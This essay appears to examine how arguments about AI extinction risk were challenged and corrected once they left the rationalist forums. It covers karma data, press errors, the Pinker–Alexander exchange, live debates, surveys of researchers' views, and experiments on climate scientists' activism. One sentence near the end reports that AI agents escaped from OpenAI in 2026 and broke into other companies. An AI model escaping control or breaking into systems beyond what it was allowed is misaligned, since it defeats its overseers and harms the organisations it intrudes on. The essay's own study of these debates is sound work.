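Forum members have often complained that voting favours the majority. One argued that many readers upvote only what they agree with, so arguments for existing beliefs have an advantage. Another pointed out that popular contributors' votes also come to count for more, which lets them promote more of the same views. Separate agreement votes should help, but even one supporter of them thought that karma still usually followed agreement.

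For one of LessWrong's reviews, in which the community reconsiders past posts, a member compared the karma of about 74 posts with their review votes. The correlation was 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that readers had heavily downvoted because of who wrote it. Karma therefore accounted for roughly 13 to 18 percent of the variation in the review votes. Another member thought the relationship was decent up to about 150 karma and unclear above that, which might mean that very popular posts attract votes partly because they are already popular.

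However, this is a weak test of accuracy. The reviewers belonged to the same community as the original voters and were judging how valuable a post was, so a mistake everyone shared would go uncorrected in both rounds. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* made a "very preliminary" comparison of karma with one person's estimates of impact for ten prize-winning posts. Ten posts are too few to settle much, and a post can have a large impact and still be wrong.

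A LessWrong member suggested that it would be more sensible to consider the scores of a post and its comments together. Readers may upvote a post with an error because they are glad somebody wrote it, and then upvote the comment that points out the error. If so, the accuracy of the votes matters less than whether readers who see the claim also see the objection.

### Newspapers, reviewers and the book's website

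A news outlet can easily correct a wrong job title, such as ABC News's description of Coxon as a safety researcher. More often in these cases, the facts were right but a condition, deadline or qualification was missing, and corrections are less suited to that problem. An outlet that left out Hubinger's view that present models posed little risk had no false statement to retract. After several newspapers confused the old and new dates for *AI 2027*, its team explained the mistake in its own post, which few Daily Mirror readers are likely to have seen.

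Fact-checkers can confirm that Hubinger gave a figure above 10 percent. They can't look up the true figure, but they can ask where his came from. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that hardly anyone in the press did this after Coxon resigned, because journalists assumed that the people making the technology must know best. On the BBC's Newsnight, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." The article also cited the linguist Emily Bender, who objected that the news presented industry figures as experts and accepted their claims uncritically, while putting critics in a "sceptics box".

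The complaint is a little too strong. Gary Marcus disputed Coxon's timing within days, and Talking Points Memo referred its readers to him for another view. Its columnist also thought left-leaning critics who dismissed the warnings as scaremongering were giving in too easily to their own assumptions.

The organisers of the 2023 pause letter seem to have corrected an error by editing the online text. Sam Altman, as quoted by the website Museum of Synthetic Voices, said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, which it wasn't. Removing the sentence corrected the error for later readers, but not for anyone who had already read the letter and didn't return to it. Altman also complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance" about where a pause was needed, an omission that would have taken much more than an edit to fix.

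Professional reviewers have more time than a presenter on live television. Clara Collier found real gaps in the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and changed her review when Max Harms showed that she had overstated one of them. But reviewers can also misjudge what is new. The reviewer in The Hinternet accused AI "enthusiasts", including Yudkowsky and Soares, of retreating over the past two years or so from predicting that machines would develop malign intentions to insisting that it was irrelevant whether they did. Yudkowsky, at least, had not retreated in this way, since he was already telling Bankless in February 2023 that the AI would neither hate people nor love them.

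MIRI had planned for some of these problems before the book existed. It planned a more detailed online reference to accompany the book, and it had thought about how people would find both. Someone would first hear about the danger through short-lived "wave" content, such as a talk show or social media, and then look up lasting "rock" content, such as a book or website. MIRI hoped that mapping this route would show where it was losing people.

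The book's website serves some of the purposes of a comment thread. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to answer objections that they treated briefly in print, such as the hope that a system trained on kind people's writing will turn out kind. They can also add examples there without slowing the book down, and respond to critics after publication. But they choose which objections to answer, and they have the last word on each. Readers can find critiques in the critics' own words through the links on 80,000 Hours' page about the Sable story.

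### The letters between Alexander and Pinker

In autumn 2026, Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander tried a slower form of argument. Pinker had been publicly sceptical of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander had turned the *AI 2027* forecast into a story. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, with money at stake and an audience vote.

Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". In his view, they reduce a complicated issue to two sides, reward put-downs, turn discussion into a struggle for dominance, and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he didn't find the experience edifying. He shared Alexander's liking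 for bets but thought people should bet on predictions they can verify, not on which speaker an audience will find more persuasive.

Alexander replied with an open letter of his own. He agreed that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, but said that finding the truth had not been his purpose. He was angry because he thought Pinker's public writing about AI was dishonourable, and he joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbade him to propose a duel. He wanted to read Pinker's own sentences back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each one.

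Pinker apologised for any unintended offence. He also conceded, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release them so recklessly. He still called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander felt a little bad that his challenge had led many podcasters and debating societies to pursue Pinker. He also accepted that AI's improvement will eventually level off, and that for now AI systems are worse than people at some things and better at others. Neither man withdrew a claim that his main conclusion depended on, although Pinker's admission about language models came closest.

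The letters did allow Alexander to check Pinker's record. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be increased without limit, because every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander went back to comments from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which Pinker had doubted that AI would get much better. One comment came from an argument about GPT-3, which couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then one more. GPT-4 could, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander also cited research in which a single general factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on any given test.

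This is good evidence against expecting AI to stop improving at any particular level, and readers can check the dates themselves. It is much less relevant to whether a more intelligent system would have goals that lead it to harm people, which is the premise specialists argue about most.

Pinker (2026) replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with "Really? Really?" as the first heading. Quillette published both of his letters and gave a reading time of 8 minutes for the first and 52 for this one. Letters let each side take as much space as it needs, but probably far fewer people finish them.

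In his second letter, Pinker quoted the *AI 2027* team's note about its most likely year and its later medians, so the correction had reached at least one hostile reader. But he quoted it just after giving Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, and remarked that 2027 was about six weeks away, which makes 2027 sound like the year everyone was supposed to die. The team was referring to the arrival of human-level AI. In the ending that Pinker had quoted a few paragraphs earlier, people die in mid-2030.

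Four days later, Robbins (2026) awarded points to both men in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, written in the novelist's voice. Robbins noticed that both men thought AI was dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They disagreed about what kind of thing AI is. An audience voting for one or the other would probably have missed how much they had in common.

### What live debates corrected

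Live debate has a slightly better record than either man suggested. In October 2023 Pope debated the podcaster Liron Shapira on Twitter about whether alignment was a solved problem. Shapira wrote on the recording's page, *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, that Pope's knowledge of machine learning had forced him to update his position. He also linked to Pope's written objections to the Bankless interview. But Pope said during the debate that alignment had been "basically solved", a bolder claim than he had made in writing that March, when he admitted how hard it is to know what modern training rewards.

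In April 2026, after the attack on Altman's house, Shapira held two debates on whether the TIME article had called for violence. In the first, *Was Yudkowsky's "Destroy A Rogue Data Center" Comment a Call For Violence?*, he defended airstrikes as a last resort against a country that violates a treaty. His guest, the engineer John Alioto, said he was misstating Yudkowsky's position, and part of their discussion was about countries that had never signed. Forum members had raised the same problem in 2023, but three years later Shapira, a well-informed supporter, still left those countries out when he described the policy.

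The second debate, *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, between Shapira and the investor Steven Balik, went less well. Shapira thought they had spent the whole discussion establishing that nobody was really calling for bombing, but Balik then said that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff".

### The seven cases compared

The table takes one prominent dispute from each case.

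| Case and disputed claim | Who challenged it | Where | How soon | What the author changed | Could the original audience see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankless interview: evolution shows that training will give AI the wrong goals | Pope | The forums | The next month | Nothing | There was none to see, and the objections were on the forums |
| TIME article: bombing a data centre in a country outside the treaty would be enforcement | Forum members and other critics | The forums and Twitter | Within days | Yudkowsky wrote two notes and made one concession | Probably not, unless they followed him on Twitter or read the forums |
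| Pause letter: OpenAI was training GPT-5 | Altman | Public remarks | Within weeks | The organisers dropped the claim, by Altman's account | Only if they reread the letter |
| *AI 2027*: the growth curve and a graph that seemed to support the dates | titotal | The forums | Two months | The team withdrew an argument, replaced the graph and later added a note about the dates | Yes, if they went back to the website |
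| The 2025 book: everyone will certainly die if anyone builds superintelligence | Shlegeris and Collier | The forums and a magazine | Within weeks | Nothing in the book, but Soares wrote "most likely" a year later | Not from the book |
| Harvard talk: training will not instil the intended goals | Kestin, with objections he had collected | On stage | Within the hour | No reported change | There was none to see, but they heard the objections and the replies |
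| Coxon's resignation: AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Marcus | His own post | Within days | No reported change | There was none to see, and few of them are likely to have read Marcus |

After the argument left the forums, people still challenged each of these claims within about two months, and usually much sooner. It was harder to get the challenge to the people who had heard the claim. Only the organisers of the pause letter and the *AI 2027* team changed the original text, and both controlled the web page it was on. Yudkowsky explained himself just as quickly after the TIME article, but he did it on Twitter.

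Authors often held firm on the forums too, so it would be unfair to blame the public formats for every author who didn't change anything. Yudkowsky was about as pessimistic after Christiano's long reply to *AGI Ruin* as before. But anyone who read *AGI Ruin* that month could easily find the reply. In the public cases, only the Harvard audience reliably heard serious objections along with the claim, because Kestin had asked other people for objections beforehand. The Bankless hosts could also have gathered objections with a few emails.

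More outsiders took part, with mixed results. Altman could correct a claim about his own company that forum members had no way of checking. Collier got Harms to concede publicly that the book did not establish its conclusion with certainty. But Pope, titotal and Shlegeris, who made three of the most detailed technical challenges, were already writing for the forums. Some outsiders also introduced new errors, including the newspapers and Pinker, who made mistakes about the dates in *AI 2027*. The table leaves out any error that nobody caught. There may be more of those in the podcasts than in the forum posts, because checking four hours of speech is tedious and few people who know the subject have a reason to do it.

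## What happened to the standing of alignment research

In March 2023 a forum member predicted that alignment research would lose its credibility because of Yudkowsky's TIME article, but began to doubt the prediction a day later. Credibility here could mean respect from machine-learning researchers; acceptance of papers by conferences and journals; funding from companies, governments and donors; or the trust of officials and the public. A field can gain one of these while losing another, so it makes sense to consider them separately.

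### Researchers' opinions before and after the publicity

The best evidence on what AI researchers think comes from a survey that Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has repeated with nearly the same questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report answers from 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023, and compare some of the answers with those from a smaller round in 2016. Everyone in the two later rounds had recently published in a leading AI conference or journal. The timing is useful because the 2022 round opened in the same month that Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, and the 2023 round followed the Bankless interview, the TIME article, the pause letter and the extinction statement.

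| What researchers said | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average chance of such an outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |
| People's concerns about AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research | – | 59% | 55% |
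| Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research barely changed in the year of the publicity. Only some participants answered this question (263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023), so allowing for sampling error alone, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 8. A collapse or a surge in the first months of the campaign is therefore very unlikely. The big increase came between 2016 and 2022, when most of the argument was still on the forums and in a few books.

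The survey defined safety research broadly, as any research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, so a respondent could support it while thinking only of biased hiring software. A question closer to alignment summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. The 2022 answers followed the same pattern.

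Researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster fell slightly. Respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The share who gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance dropped by 10 percentage points in a year, which is more than chance would explain. Perhaps the campaign irritated some researchers into giving lower numbers. Using ChatGPT for most of a year may also have reassured them. The 2023 survey covered four more conferences and journals, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from these held similar opinions.

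The question about misunderstanding is the closest to a direct test of whether advocates embarrassed the field. Slightly fewer researchers blamed misunderstanding in 2023 than in 2022. The number should have risen if Yudkowsky's interviews had convinced researchers that worried people didn't know what they were talking about. The question didn't say whose concerns it meant, so some respondents were probably thinking of the general public.

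Few researchers wanted what MIRI would soon demand. When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 5 percent chose "much slower" and 30 percent "somewhat slower", while 39 percent chose a faster pace.

The survey's best-known number is the median answer of 5 percent to a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians on its other extinction questions were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines that followed and suggested that the survey leaned towards alarm. Critics are right that researchers have no special ability to foresee extinction, which is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement of the danger. This hardly affects comparisons between years, though,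 because the same group asked much the same questions each time.

The comparison stops before *AI 2027*, the book and the incidents of 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a forum member asked for newer figures, and Grace replied that the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by the end of that October.

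### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, most of whom worked at universities, in the summer of 2024. The survey included a more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk and 4 percent alignment and control. Malicious use (11 percent), misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and jobs (7 percent) were all more common.

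O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent as a corrective to public talk of extinction. It shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but it doesn't show that they dismiss the risk. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance at some distant date may worry more about fake videos at the next election. The result is therefore compatible with the 2023 survey, in which 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while between 41 and 51 percent gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. Adding the London group's categories for superintelligent or sentient AI and for human disempowerment raises the total to about 10 percent at most.

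The answers contain a little evidence of irritation with the warnings. About 5 percent of respondents worried most about hype, slightly more than worried most about existential risk. One complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". But the category mainly covers exaggerated promises, so many of these respondents were probably annoyed with AI companies. Researchers who didn't think artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name hype as their main worry (10 percent, compared with 2 percent of those who did).

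Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, suggests in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the language of existential risk has grown from a niche Silicon Valley ideology into a more mainstream way of thinking about AI. Advocates might welcome this conclusion, and it is plausible, but a survey that asks a question once can't show growth. The group also analysed answers from only about 4 percent of the 99,516 people it invited, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

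Surveys that ask about benefits as well as risks find that AI researchers are more hopeful than the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison by the Pew Research Center in which more than 1,000 authors of AI papers were much more optimistic than ordinary Americans about AI's effects on medicine, education and the economy. But O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

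### Respect for the work without the alarm

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts helps separate opinions of alignment work from opinions of the warnings about risk. Field found that 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, so many who doubted the warnings evidently did not object to the work.

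Many of the experts knew too little about alignment research to have thought well of it in the first place. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and 58 percent were in the same position with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Safety researchers strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, while academics and engineers leaned slightly towards it. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

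Researchers can also disagree about the danger without holding each other in contempt. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides differed mainly in what they expected to happen and what they thought would cause it, and much less in their values. Podcast guests are an unusual group, but a researcher who thinks a colleague has misjudged how fast AI will improve can still respect that colleague's experiments.

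### Papers, money and jobs

It is hard to judge how well conferences have accepted alignment research from the number of papers, because many alignment researchers chose not to submit any. An increase could mean that reviewers have become friendlier or that more researchers have started submitting. Forum members have argued about whether to submit. Some thought that writing for reviewers forces people to be clearer, and that reviewers would quickly identify some forum posts that unknowingly repeated earlier work. A member then working on alignment full-time replied that getting a paper into a conference can halve a person's research output, and that a readable blog post and a few emails often reach more of the right people. An outsider who sympathised with the field found its isolation "super-frustrating".

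By 2026, many people had academic publications on the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which asks experts for their judgements over several rounds. Of its 272 experts on AI risk, 85 percent had produced at least three substantive works. Among those who named a type of employer, 45 percent worked at universities and 4 percent at frontier AI companies. The study lists 46 percent of participants under AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, apparently as an area of expertise. That is a respectable academic presence for the forums' central worry, but the organisers were looking for such people, and there is no matching group from 2022 to compare them with.

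AI companies employed alignment researchers before the public campaign. Google DeepMind had an alignment team by 2022, when eight of its members rated *AGI Ruin*. Companies also have a commercial reason to hire people who can make models do what users want, whatever they think about extinction. The senior positions that Hubinger and Marks hold at Anthropic are therefore weak evidence that publicity raised the field's status. MIRI, meanwhile, moved away from research, so the best-known campaigners and the people with the largest research teams increasingly worked at different organizations.

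Spending totals would also be hard to interpret. A company that spends more on making its chatbot refuse dangerous requests can count the money as safety spending, though Yudkowsky might expect little of that work to help with superintelligence. Crediting advocates with an increase requires evidence that the money went to alignment and that the company wouldn't have spent it anyway.

### Officials and the public

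Surveys provide very little evidence on whether officials trust alignment researchers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 and identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, which asked 690 local officials about uses such as driverless cars and automated surgery. Both studies concern opinions of the technology, and an official could fear AI without trusting the people who warn about it.

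Politicians' actions are more informative. ControlAI's campaign in Parliament and Sanders's bill show that campaigners have gained access to legislators, though they have had less success with governments. Politicians may support a ban because they worry about jobs, without having any view on alignment research.

Surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory suggest that the public has become more aware of the danger from AI, but people can be aware of a danger without trusting the researchers who warn about it. Researchers who study public trust in climate scientists ask people how competent and credible a scientist seems. A pollster could ask the same about alignment researchers.

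### How advocacy might hurt or help

The argument that advocacy harmed the standing of alignment research starts with how certain the advocates sounded. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts everyone's death, while the median AI researcher in 2023 gave extinction or something similarly bad a chance of 5 or 10 percent. The two forecasts assume different conditions, but that doesn't explain most of the gap. A researcher who knows alignment only through the book could easily assume that everyone in the field is equally certain and dismiss the research along with the claim.

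MIRI's certainty is unusual even among people who work on the risk. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders and thinkers in AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent. One critic objected that the organisers had picked people partly because they already agreed with one another, which makes their distance from MIRI more striking.

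Campaigning can also make research harder to trust, as it did with Soares's study of the audience at his own Harvard talk. And campaigns attract people whom researchers would not have chosen to represent them, such as John Sherman, who made a remark about burning down the labs.

The argument that advocacy helped is mostly that it made people feel freer to discuss the risk. The extinction statement showed worried researchers how many others shared their concern. A researcher at an AI company who puts the risk at 10 percent might once have sounded alarming, but sounds moderate next to the book. Publicity can also bring in recruits, as the TIME article did with Sherman, but this helps alignment research only if some of them become researchers.

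### Experiments on climate scientists who campaign

Climate scientists have worried about the same trade-off for much longer. According to *Controversy matters*, scientists on both sides of their debate have relied more on assumptions and anecdotes than on evidence. But in several experiments, members of the public have read about a scientist and rated them.

The most cited experiment on whether advocacy harms scientists' credibility dates from 2014. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?*, John Kotcher's team showed Americans a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts attributed to him. Five of the six posts did not harm his credibility or that of other climate scientists, according to PsyPost (2017). The exception was a post in favour of nuclear power.

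Later experiments tested stronger forms of campaigning. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) described a protest against oil and gas drilling that was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) had each participant rate one scientist who was an activist and one who wasn't. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025) used invented academic profiles with political posts modelled on real ones.

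| Experiment | Participants | What the scientist did | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher's team | 1,235 Americans | Posted one of six statements on Facebook | No harm from five, some from supporting nuclear power |
| Dablander and colleagues | 2,856 Americans | Joined a protest, compared with only endorsing it | No loss |
| Thürmer and colleagues, first study | 491 Americans | Went to rallies and wrote to politicians, compared with giving public talks | Seemed slightly less competent (about 0.15 standard deviations) |
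| Thürmer and colleagues, second study | 636 Americans | Civil disobedience, compared with only teaching and research | Seemed less competent, and trust in the scientist's field fell too |
| Alabrese and colleagues | 1,700 Americans, then 2,000 more | Posted moderate or strong party-political opinions, compared with neutral posts | 7 to 11 percent lower for Democrats, 9 to 39 percent lower for Republicans |

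An effect of 0.15 standard deviations is small. If the differences between participants' two ratings followed a bell curve, about 56 percent of them would rate the activist lower and 44 percent higher. Thürmer and colleagues found no effect on how persuasive the scientist was.

The experiments disagree less than they seem to. Dablander and colleagues tested whether joining a protest harms a scientist's standing more than endorsing one, and found that it didn't. They had no scientist who neither joined nor endorsed the protest, so endorsing it may itself have done harm that they couldn't detect. Thürmer and colleagues did include such a scientist. But their first activist scientist also told participants that there was no strong divide between the scientist's research and activism, and some may have objected to that more than to the rallies.

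What a scientist asks for also seems to matter. Thürmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which scientists who suggested education campaigns gained credibility, but those who recommended regulation didn't. In a survey described in Scientific American, only 51 percent of Germans and 62 percent of Americans supported scientists advocating carbon taxes. *A little bit of activism increases trust in climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 Dutch people with a milder text about greening gardens, which few readers could find threatening.

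Campaigners who take the risk also can't count on a large benefit. In the experiment by Dablander and colleagues, a scientist's support for the protest didn't make people more favourable to the activists or more opposed to drilling.

### How far the comparison holds

These results make it unlikely that campaigning automatically ruins a scientist's reputation with the public. Scientists may also overestimate the risk. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty for political posts, and the scientists expected a larger one than the experiment found. The forum members who feared publicity may have made the same mistake.

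But a climate scientist at a rally has most of the profession behind the basic claim that people are warming the planet, whereas an alignment researcher who says that superintelligence will kill everyone is asking the public to take one side in a dispute among specialists. Yudkowsky's op-ed predicted that everyone would die and proposed destroying data centres by airstrike. The experiments with climate scientists didn't test statements like these, so the op-ed could have done more harm than they suggest.

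The comparison may be too gloomy, because the penalties that Alabrese and colleagues found came largely from people who disliked the other party's scientists. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both support a ban on superintelligence, so a researcher who joins them isn't obviously taking a party's side. That could change if voters come to see the ban as Sanders's policy.

The biggest gap is that the experiments measured public opinion. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes scientists' fear of losing the public's trust from their fear that other scientists will doubt their ability to produce objective knowledge. Only other scientists can properly judge that ability. For alignment research, the second fear is about machine-learning researchers, who review its papers, sit on hiring committees and decide whether to read its results. An experiment in which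 Americans rate an invented climate scientist doesn't show how machine-learning researchers would react to advocacy by alignment researchers.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether campaigning discredits alignment research, but nobody has yet run the experiment. They would ask a few hundred machine-learning researchers to review the same alignment paper, after telling half of them that its author campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. If the two groups gave similar scores, the fear that campaigning discredits the research would look much weaker.

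### What advocates can take credit for

Even a clear change in researchers' opinions after 2023 would have several possible causes. ChatGPT came out three months before the Bankless interview and showed millions of people what AI could do. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio then warned of extinction, and most machine-learning researchers have better reasons to listen to them than to a forum writer. AI companies were hiring, and in 2026 agents escaped from OpenAI and broke into other companies. Each of these could have made alignment research look more important even if Yudkowsky had kept writing only for LessWrong.

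The survey by Grace and colleagues gives a hint of how much the technology mattered. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast of when machines would outdo people at everything moved 13 years earlier, but their support for safety research rose by only 2 points. The survey could detect shifts in opinion, and the clearest was in what researchers expected AI to be able to do soon. The warnings could still have won over some researchers and put off others, so that the two effects cancelled out.

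The causes are also hard to separate. Hinton and Bengio reached many people through statements that advocates wrote and organised. MIRI says that ChatGPT and GPT-4 made outsiders willing to discuss the danger. The incidents of 2026 would have made news anyway, but people who had read the book or *AI 2027* already had an explanation for them.

Advocates can take the most credit where their influence can be traced, as with the extinction statement, ControlAI's bill and the higher estimates of extinction risk among survey participants who read Yudkowsky's TIME article. These are gains in attention and political access. There is no similar evidence linking the article or the book to an accepted paper, a research grant or a job on a company's alignment team.
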